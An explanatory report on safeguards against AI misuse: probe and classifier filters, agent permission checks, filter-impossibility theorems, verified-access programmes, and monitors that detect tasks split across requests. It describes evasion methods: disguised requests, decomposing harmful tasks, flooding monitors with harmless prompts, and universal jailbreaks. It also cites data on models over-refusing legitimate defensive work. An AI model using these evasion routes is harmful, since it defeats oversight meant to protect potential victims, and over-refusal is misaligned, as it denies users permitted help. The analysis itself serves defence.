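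Training a probe like this is hard because harmful answers often begin harmlessly. Suppose two answers start with the same paragraph, but only one goes on to describe a weapon. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give the shared paragraph a 50 per cent chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. The probe could then treat the opening as harmless and flag the answer when the dangerous part appeared.

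Probes need very little computation and can also be faster than separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports tests in which separate safety classifiers took 50 to 90 milliseconds, while a probe added about 4 milliseconds to a model that was already running.

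The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe checked all traffic and passed about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger classifier. The system then combined the two scores, before converting them to a probability:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On a fixed set of jailbreaks, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than either alone, probably because the two made different mistakes. It also worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers.

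| System | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system therefore used about one-fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add only about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak.

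Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 per cent in the original study to 0.05 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old pair refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic. Measured against that version, the final system reduced refusals by about a third. It also refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs. Its clearest advantage is that it needs little computation, which makes it practical to check everything.

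The evidence on jailbreaks has limits too. Participants in a reward programme for attacking the two-stage cascade found no universal jailbreak that gave as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Although these testers attacked the cascade without the probe, their results suggest that a reward programme can miss what the most skilled attackers would find. In early 2026 *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reported the first fully automated universal jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers.

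### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published by Google DeepMind in January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues tried to use probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input, so they are input filters, but they use much the same technique as Anthropic's output checks.

The researchers' main difficulty was the length of prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several large programs, and a harmful request might take up only a few lines. A simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of attacks in very long prompts. The researchers instead chose a probe that looked for the most suspicious run of ten tokens, which missed 3 per cent. This probe needed training only on shorter prompts, whereas training on long ones cost about 22 times as much.

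Google's cascade also works slightly differently from Anthropic's. It accepts the probe's decision when the score is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between to a language model. This was slightly more accurate than checking everything with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though within the margin of error, and cost roughly a fiftieth as much.

The probes were much less reliable against disguised requests. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also judged only the prompt, missed 21 per cent. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the safeguard. They name probes on the model's outputs as an important next step.

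These numbers don't show that Anthropic's system is better. Google measured the share of disguised prompts that got past a probe, while Anthropic counted attacks that produced detailed answers to most of a set of questions. Cyberattacks are also especially hard for a classifier to detect, because harmful requests closely resemble ordinary programming and security work.

Other developers have adopted similar arrangements. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about chip design that reviews current safeguards, OpenAI checks GPT-5's thinking models for biological misuse in two steps. A fast classifier identifies the topic, and a reasoning model then decides whether the system can show the response. These checks cover users' messages, final answers and tool use.

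### Harm in the relation between request and answer

The exchange classifier works because it evaluates a request and its answer together, and the two can be dangerous in combination even when each is harmless alone. For example, "Yes, that amount would be enough" is harmless after a question about flour but could be dangerous after a question about poison. If separate classifiers label the request and the answer as harmless, combining their results won't reveal the problem.

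Context can also show that an exchange is innocent. A technical passage about a toxin might look suspicious alone but be a reasonable answer to a question about treating patients. This may partly explain why the exchange classifier refused about half as much real traffic as the old pair, although the two systems guarded different models and their traffic may also have differed.

An exchange classifier acts as an input filter when it blocks a prompt before the model has written anything, and as output prevention when it stops an answer. The strongest design seems to do both, because an early block avoids producing harmful text, while a later one can use evidence that didn't exist when the request arrived.

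A system with access to both sides of a conversation may block every answer to a suspicious request, including refusals. Alfano and colleagues tried to avoid this by dividing long conversations into pieces and labelling each one separately. Their probe has one threshold for requests and another for the model's output. It can flag a harmful request, let the model's refusal through, and flag the conversation again if the model later starts to help.

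The researchers set each monitor's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a set of difficult examples. In a separate test, their probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7 per cent for Kimi K3 as a monitor. The probe flagged only 0.56 per cent of ordinary programming sessions. These results are promising, but a language model supplied the labels, so they partly measure how well the probe reproduces that model's judgement. The researchers had also trained the probe specifically to detect cyber misuse, whereas Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model. On single requests outside a long session, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when false positives had to be rare.

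Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. When they counted every attack that the probe flagged before the response ended as blocked, the overall success rate fell from 8.27 per cent to 0.56 per cent. Most flags came before the answer began, so the probe acted mainly as an input filter. However, the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe, and at least one attack still succeeded for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested.

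Even an exchange classifier can miss harm that depends on something outside the exchange, such as a project split over many requests.

### When the output is an action

A chatbot's answer usually does harm only after someone acts on it, but an AI agent can do harm while it is still working. Suppose someone tells an agent to clean up a company's server, and it runs twenty commands before writing a summary. If the third command deletes the only copy of the customer database, checking the summary is too late to prevent the loss. Sending an email or transferring money may be just as hard to undo.

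For actions like these, it makes sense to hold back the complete command until the check has finished, because an email can't be stopped halfway like a sentence can. Waiting an extra second is usually worth it to prevent permanent damage. The system could still let the agent read files or draft text without waiting, since those steps change little.

Classifiers can also help stop an action before it takes effect. Alfano and colleagues grouped each harmful tool call (an agent's instruction to another program) with the reasoning that led to it, so their probe could flag an action while the model was still planning it. In one simulated session, a user presented destroying billing records as a routine part of closing an account. The probe flagged the request, the agent's reasoning and the command, while Kimi K3 flagged none of them.

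The timing of such warnings matters more for agents than for chatbots. In the ExploitBench test, Fable 5's safeguards took 27 turns on average to trigger. That delay did no damage on a practice target, but an agent attacking a real network might have stolen data by then.

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that agents with access to sensitive tools, such as banking software, need fixed rules as well as classifiers, because classifiers sometimes make mistakes. A permission check is ordinary software that compares a proposed action with a list of what the agent may do. It might let an agent view an account but not make payments, or let it make only payments below $500. If the software works correctly, rewording a request can't get around the limit.

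A permission check blocks only what its rules forbid, though. An agent that may run any command on a computer can do almost anything, and a permitted action may be part of a crime that the rules can't detect. Asking the user to approve each action can prevent accidents, but it does little against misuse because the user may want the harm to happen. To prevent misuse, someone other than the user, such as the provider, an employer or the bank, has to set the limits.

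Information-flow rules also depend on where the agent's information came from. The system labels each piece of data, for instance as confidential or untrusted, and anything the agent produces from it inherits the label. Rules can then block certain combinations of label and action, so the same email or payment could be allowed in one session and blocked in another. An agent that has read confidential medical records might be allowed to summarise them for a doctor but not to email the summary outside the hospital. An agent that has read an untrusted web page might lose access to a bank account, in case the page contains hidden instructions.

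Siddiqui and colleagues consider this approach promising because it can provide guarantees that classifiers can't. But the guarantees depend on correct labels, which are often hard to obtain. Marking every output as confidential because the agent once read a confidential file would be safe but could make the agent almost useless. Working out which pieces of information influenced an output can take more computation than producing the output.

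Research on protecting agents' actions has also lagged behind research on their inputs. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About 66 per cent dealt mainly with agents' inputs, such as jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and only 4.7 per cent with weaknesses in how agents act, such as the misuse of tools. Papers about attacks outnumbered papers about defences by almost four to one.

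## Requests whose purpose cannot be read from the text

Even a classifier that interpreted every request and answer perfectly could not always determine what to block. For example, a hospital's security team might find a strange program on a server and ask a chatbot how the program restarts after every reboot. A criminal who wants to write such a program could ask the question in the same words, and the answer would help both of them.

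Models that react to alarming words therefore tend to obstruct defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. It finds that models systematically refuse legitimate requests containing security terms. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that models in that study refused defensive requests 2.72 times as often as neutral ones, and that they refused 43.8 per cent of tasks about making a system more secure and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malware. The figures come from a single competition, so they don't show how often models refuse defenders in general.

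### Four classes of cybersecurity request

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity work that the model's classifiers should and shouldn't block. It has four classes.

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of a power or water supply | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking into its network; writing code that exploits a flaw | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
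| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging; analysing logs | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as getting past antivirus software. It blocks them anyway because they have a high potential for harm and often appear in real attacks.

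The high-risk class is the hardest to judge from the text because it covers work that security professionals do every day. Companies hire testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. Without the company's permission, the same actions would be a crime. Anthropic writes that context separates the two cases: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier that processes the tester's commands has no access to the contract that authorizes them.

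A request's risk level can also change while its wording stays the same. Anthropic treats searching for software flaws as low risk if other widely available models or tools could find them, and as high risk otherwise. Some high-risk requests therefore become low risk when a competitor releases a better model.

Users can explain why they are asking, but anyone can claim to have permission. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* treats such claims as useful for sorting requests but not as proof of who the user is.

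*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging requests by the work they involve rather than by what users say about their intentions. It rates a request on five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much defenders would benefit, how often legitimate users need such help, and how technically complex the task is. This would make refusals more consistent and give users less reason to lie.

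A rule based only on content must treat identical requests alike. If 990 authorised testers and 10 criminals send the same request, the system has to help all 1,000 or refuse them all. The rule's designers can choose the less harmful mistake, but they can't avoid both.

### Can a filter always work out what a text means?

Some theorists also argue that filters can't always determine what a text means or does. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues give three separate arguments for this in *LLM Censorship* (2023).

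Their first argument, about programs, assumes that the provider wants to forbid programs because of what they do, and that the model can write any program. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, shows that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, a program might carry out a long calculation and then delete every file on the computer. To determine whether it will delete anything, a filter would have to determine whether the calculation ever ends, which no algorithm can do for all programs. No filter can therefore sort every program correctly into permitted and forbidden.

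Glukhov and colleagues concede that this doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce answers of limited length. But they point out that antivirus researchers still find it very hard to tell what an unfamiliar program will do, especially when its author is trying to hide it.

The second argument does apply to answers of limited length. It has three premises:

- If a text is forbidden, so is any disguised version that the reader can turn back into the original.
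- The model can follow instructions to disguise its answers.
- The filter doesn't know which disguises the reader can undo.

Any harmless-looking answer might then conceal a forbidden one. A filter that had to work with certainty would therefore have to block every answer or none.

This conclusion depends heavily on the demand for certainty. A recipe for soup could in theory be a coded message about explosives, but that is so unlikely that a well-designed filter would allow it. The second argument also applies only to filters that check the answer alone, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that this strict result doesn't cover methods that also check the request, such as exchange classifiers.

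A third argument is that people can combine permitted parts into a forbidden whole. Suppose a company keeps its total sales secret but will tell anyone the sales of any single shop. Someone could ask about each shop and add up the answers to get the total. Similarly, a user can divide a harmful project into harmless tasks and ask about each in a separate conversation. A filter that judges one conversation at a time could assess every part correctly and still miss the project. Detecting the pattern requires comparing requests across conversations, which is mostly a job for after-the-fact monitoring.

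This works only for a user who knows how to divide the project and reassemble the pieces, and someone who knows that much may gain little from the model's help. But Glukhov and colleagues note that a user might also get the plan from the model. This seems more likely now that models are much better at planning than they were in 2023.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a perfect filter as one that blocks every answer a rule forbids and passes every answer it permits. The paper proves that, if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks the rule. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases but not for a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run. For an undecidable rule like the second, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts,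 and any filter that blocks all the forbidden ones must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong only rarely. Square numbers, for example, are infinite in number but make up only 0.1 per cent of the numbers up to a million, and an even smaller share of those up to a billion. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error and doesn't show that filters are ineffective.

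However, they also prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions if it sees each action just before it happens and can stop it. Such a monitor doesn't have to predict what a program will do, because it checks each action when the program attempts it. This supports the case for permission checks on AI agents, though the monitor still can't determine whether a permitted action serves a good purpose.

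### Filters that are weaker than the model

Glukhov and colleagues ask what any filter could do, even with unlimited time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that have to work quickly. Their main theorem, about filters on prompts, rests on these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. If it didn't, the provider could use the filter in place of the model.
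- The filter can't see the model's parameters or internal workings while it is in use.
- Innocent prompts are very varied, so the filter can't simply approve a short list of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a fixed amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers widely believe in them but haven't proved that they exist.

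Ball and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, no fast filter for some models can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Roughly, the harmful content is hidden in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter does not.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters on answers. For any model, they can construct a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's harmful answers look just like the first model's safe ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so their theorem matters most for answers whose effects are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan that quietly discriminates against certain customers.

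Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. This goes further than their theorems. The main theorem shows that some models defeat every fast filter, not that all models do, and its proof relies on a model built to look for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues accept that this model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography often look contrived until someone exploits them, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million. That is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that today's models share the constructed model's weakness.

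The theorem about prompts also doesn't cover activation probes, because they read the model's internal states. Glukhov and colleagues left such methods out of their analysis too. Google's results with disguised requests suggest that probes may have their own weaknesses, but these theorems don't establish them.

### Filters that only raise costs

These results matter less to a provider that only wants to make misuse harder than to one that promised its filter would never fail. In the earlier formula for expected harm, a filter lowers the chance that an attempt gets usable help. The theorems imply that for some models and rules this chance can't be zero, but they don't show whether it is 50 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Nor do they show how much time or skill an attacker needs. The most successful attack on Anthropic's exchange classifier took 100 hours, and many people would have given up long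 before that.

Experiments with weaker filters are consistent with this. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) tested a range of models with different kinds of filter, using prompts designed to get harmful answers. The estimated rate of harmful output fell as the filters used more computation, but it levelled off above zero. This may reflect the particular filters tested as much as a limit on filters in general. Even so, a filter that cuts harmful answers from 20 per cent to 1 per cent is well worth having, as long as no one treats it as a guarantee.

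Amer and colleagues suggest that a regulator could set a maximum error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated kind of attacker, instead of requiring that a system never produce a certain kind of answer. A company can test whether it has met a requirement like that.

### Verified access

Verified access gives wider capabilities only to people or organisations whose identity and purpose someone has checked. It is a fourth kind of safeguard, because the check on who may ask happens before any request is made. Suppose a check approves 900 of the 990 testers in the earlier example and one of the 10 criminals. The system can then help those 900 testers and refuse the other nine criminals, which no filter based on the text alone could do.

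*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how access controls could work in biology. The provider and outside experts would divide sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a check for each. Anyone could ask about basic biology. Questions about gene-editing protocols might require proof of identity, and those about the surface proteins of viruses might require a biosafety certificate. When a classifier detects that an answer belongs to a restricted category, the system would look up the user's credentials and either continue or explain which check the user needs to pass.

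This still requires a classifier, but recognising that an answer is about viral proteins is easier than working out why someone wants to know.

Wybitul argues that if a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, verification can only help legitimate users, because they can either accept the refusal, as they do now, or prove who they are. Requiring it for questions that a system currently answers would burden many harmless users. It would also make it harder for attackers to piece together a forbidden answer from permitted questions, because they would need credentials for those questions too. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. The proposal was purely conceptual, but Anthropic and OpenAI now run something similar for cybersecurity.

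### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

For most work outside cybersecurity and biology, vetted users of Mythos 5.2 gain little over users of Fable 5.2. In results listed on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific research tasks, and the company attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards.

Security teams apply for access to Mythos, or for fewer blocks on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, through the Cyber Verification Program. The program has had three tiers since October 2026.

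| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Main checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a suspected flaw is real | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Also evidence of security work, such as an accreditation, certified staff or past test reports |
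| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Also proof of authority to test such systems, in a review with the US government |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also attest that they protect their accounts, which for the two higher tiers includes running background checks on staff and using devices the organisation controls. An attestation is weaker evidence than an inspection because Anthropic mostly relies on the applicant's word.

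Approval reduces the safeguards but doesn't remove them. Every tier still bans extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock a service offline, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology safeguards also stay in place. Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt.

Defense Access covers incident response and malware analysis, which Anthropic had classed as benign a few months earlier. This suggests that Anthropic's classifiers still block a good deal of benign work, and that some defenders have to identify themselves to avoid being blocked by mistake.

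### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched its scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now part of a group of security products called Daybreak and has two main tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and individual adults can apply for it. Daybreak Red is for advanced security tests and is generally open only to approved businesses.

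The tier determines which models become less likely to refuse. Members of Blue get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, for example, but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval as well as Red. The reduced safeguards are off by default, so members must switch them on. Members may not pass them on to their own customers.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants go through a government ID check and know-your-customer checks. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that confirms who is signing in. OpenAI withdraws access from individuals who stop meeting the security requirements.

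### Verified people can still cause harm

Checking a passport can confirm a user's identity but not their intentions. A qualified security tester might attack a former employer or go beyond what a client has agreed to. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams applying for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this is a general promise, and individual requests don't come with signed permission.

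Supporters of verified access reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that verification reduces the risk of misuse in combination with other safeguards, though the company doesn't expect it to prevent all misuse. Someone whose employer and passport number are on file also has more to lose than someone with an anonymous account. Wybitul expects simple identity checks, which cost less than $2 per person, to be useful mainly as a deterrent and as a record for investigators. That record also creates a privacy risk because it links named people to sensitive questions.

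Attackers can also take over or borrow a trusted person's access. In April 2026 a small group on the chat service Discord began using Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, without permission. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, cites a Bloomberg report that one member was an outside contractor for Anthropic. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access.

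The risk of a compromised account rises sharply with the number of users. If each user has an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of losing control of their account, the chance that at least one does is about 2.5 per cent with 25 users and about 95 per cent with 3,000. This is a good argument for the limits on Anthropic's higher tiers and for OpenAI's security keys. However, these measures protect accounts, and the Discord group seems to have got in through a contractor's systems.

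*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* recommends that an independent body issue credentials that expire and can be revoked and audited. This would limit how long a thief could use a stolen credential, but the thief might still do a lot of damage in a few days.

### Who gets left out

Strict checks favour large organisations in rich countries. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* warns against concentrating AI cybersecurity capabilities in a few well-resourced organisations and argues that open models give other defenders the tools attackers can already access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes concern that most governments and central banks could come to depend on US companies for their security. The June export controls made that concern more concrete. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that countries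 may turn to Chinese AI if the US can withhold its models at will.

Both companies' rules exclude some legitimate defenders. An independent researcher can't apply for either company's higher tier, however skilled they are, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic does have a separate route for small testing firms that lack formal accreditation. These firms need at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work.

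One reply is that defenders can benefit from a model without using it directly. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model. It therefore lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't ask the model for an attack. It is also giving $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software. The scans are a sensible way to help a hospital that needs its software fixed, but they don't help a small testing firm that has to show an attack would work.

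People can benefit even more indirectly when the makers of widely used software get access first. The national security publication Lawfare describes a 2025 proposal for coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple and the Linux Foundation, which could fix flaws before attackers found them. Project Glasswing works in much the same way, and Anthropic has extended it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. But users are protected only once they install the fixes, and hospitals and utilities are often slow to do so.

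*Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, argues for restricting access because it gives defenders time. This is probably the best argument for restriction, but it also shows why the benefit is temporary. Keeping criminals away from Mythos 5 achieves much less now that they can download the comparable Kimi K3.1 Pro, while defenders who fail the access checks still lose time and convenience. The checks are easier to justify for Mythos 5.2, as long as it remains ahead of the open models.

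### Companies as gatekeepers

Verified access also gives AI companies power over an industry they increasingly compete in. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company that gets access can build products its rivals can't match. Axios adds that selective access lets the AI companies keep dangerous abilities away from attackers while still making money from them, so the safety arguments for selective access also serve the companies' commercial interests. That is a reason for outsiders to check those arguments, though it doesn't make them wrong.

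Panellists quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* broadly agreed that companies' internal deliberations are an inadequate basis for these decisions. The Stimson Center goes further and argues that restricting access to advanced models does more harm than good in the long run.

Published criteria address part of this objection. Anthropic lists the evidence it accepts, much of it from independent bodies such as CREST, which accredits security testers. But meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also removed some individuals' access because of an error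 in its verification process, and told them that reapplying might not restore it.

Governments could take over some of these decisions, as the US government already does in part for Specialized Access. This would make the companies less powerful, but it would not reassure a foreign electric utility, which would then need approval from both Anthropic and the US government. An independent appeals body would probably be a better remedy, especially if it could hear complaints from foreign applicants.

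## Detection after the fact: finding misuse across many requests

A person who has passed an identity check and words each request carefully may never trigger a filter. The provider can still discover misuse later if it has kept the requests and answers and can compare them.

### What a stored record adds

Some harmful projects show up only across several conversations. Axios quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which a user asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but someone who asks both could be preparing an attack.

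In January 2025 a bomber blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), the bomber had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb. The connection is much easier to see in hindsight, because many people ask about fireworks and ammunition. Even a monitor that compared all three questions might not have flagged them.

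Reviewing many requests together makes repetition easier to detect. A single refused prompt is weak evidence of a user's intent, but hundreds of slight variations on it suggest that someone is searching for a jailbreak. A filter that judges each prompt alone would miss this pattern.

A provider can also use its records to link accounts. Brown and colleagues describe an OpenAI report on people who used its models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do, so OpenAI had to compare many users' requests to detect the fraud.

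Individual requests also look normal when they are made with stolen credentials. An API key is a code that lets software use an account, so whoever steals one appears to be the legitimate customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A filter would have to recognise each request as part of an attack, but comparing requests with the account's history might reveal a sudden change in the kind of work being done.

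### From a log to a confirmed case

To detect misuse across many requests, a provider must store them so that it can compare them later. Automated systems then search the stored conversations for suspicious patterns. These searches can be slower and more thorough than a live filter because no user is waiting for an answer.

Human reviewers usually interpret the resulting flags. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers, and looks for patterns of behaviour more than isolated exchanges. Anthropic also combines automated detection with human review.

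According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company's staff can't read stored conversations with its most capable models by default. When an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

The reviewer then has to consider innocent explanations. A user who asks how to break into a network may be an authorised tester, and an account that looks malicious may have been stolen from the company that owns it. Outside evidence, such as a security company's report on the same attack, can help the reviewer decide.

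*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic staff assess confirmed cases of misuse. They summarise an account's activity and match it to a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also give the account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seems to be, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity did or could do.

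The score adds these parts together, unlike the earlier formula for expected harm, which multiplies its factors. Suppose an inexperienced user with no harmful intent accidentally gets a model to write an attack program that can spread by itself. Multiplying by intent would give a score of zero, even though the provider would want to know that its model had produced such a program. Adding the parts gives a score above zero. The drawback is that a high score doesn't mean an attack is likely to succeed.

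An account can be among the most dangerous without making the most alarming requests. The attacker behind a large espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 had a risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The attacker stood out by building software that let Claude carry out many stages of the attack without help. Ranking accounts by the number of suspicious techniques could easily have placed this one too low.

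A serious limitation of detection after the fact is that an attack can finish before the review starts. In one case that Anthropic investigated, criminals used a single stolen access code to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A review that began the next morning could have protected later victims but not the first.

### Testing monitors that remember

Brown and colleagues tested how well monitors can detect a harmful task that someone has divided into separate, harmless-looking questions. They first needed tasks that a safe model would refuse and a weak model couldn't do, because a task that any freely available model can complete can't be used to measure uplift.

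GPT-4.1 created the tasks by rewriting existing multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity to make them more dangerous. A question was kept only if several capable models agreed on the answer, a model with strong safety training refused to answer it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Only about 1 per cent of the candidates passed, leaving 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

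The simulated attacker had a weak model without safeguards and access to a stronger model with safeguards. The weak model split each task into smaller questions, sent them to the strong model and combined the answers. Brown and colleagues measured uplift as the increase in the attacker's success rate over that of the weak model alone.

GPT-5 answered the biology questions correctly only 1.3 per cent of the time when asked directly, mostly because it refused. That rose to 18.7 per cent under the best conventional jailbreak and 50.6 per cent when the attacker divided the task. The weak model alone did little better than guessing. Attackers with better open-weight models generally gained less, and in one combination gained nothing. The gains were also smaller for cybersecurity.

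The experiment uses multiple-choice questions, and choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out a biological attack. The models it tests are also from 2025. It is more useful for comparing monitors than for estimating how much danger a current model adds.

The harmless examples were also biology questions, which made them difficult to distinguish from the harmful ones. Brown and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

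| Monitor | What it judges | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard, a small safety classifier | One prompt | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard, after training on examples of the attack | One prompt | 0.76 |
| The same trained version | A user's most suspicious prompts | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general model | One prompt | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | A user's most suspicious prompts | 0.86 |

Memory helped the larger model much more than the small classifier, probably because finding a connection between prompts takes more reasoning than scoring a single prompt. Even after training, the small classifier was much worse at recognising parts of a divided task than at recognising ordinary jailbreaks, for which its AUC was 0.89.

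Detection also depended on which prompts the monitor kept. Brown and colleagues first tried keeping a user's latest prompts, as many as the monitor could read at once. This worked when about half the attacker's prompts were harmful, but an attacker could push the harmful ones out by sending enough harmless ones. They then kept the prompts that had looked most suspicious individually, up to 30, however old they were.

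This second method held up better as the attacker added harmless prompts. When one prompt in 400 was harmful and the monitor caught 90 per cent of its targets, 18.4 per cent of its flags were correct, compared with 0.4 per cent for a monitor that judged prompts singly. This comparison overstates the benefit of memory, because the 18.4 per cent figure counts users while the 0.4 per cent figure counts prompts, and adding harmless prompts makes harmful prompts rarer without making attackers rarer. More than four in five flags were still wrong, so the method is suitable for choosing cases to investigate but not for banning people automatically.

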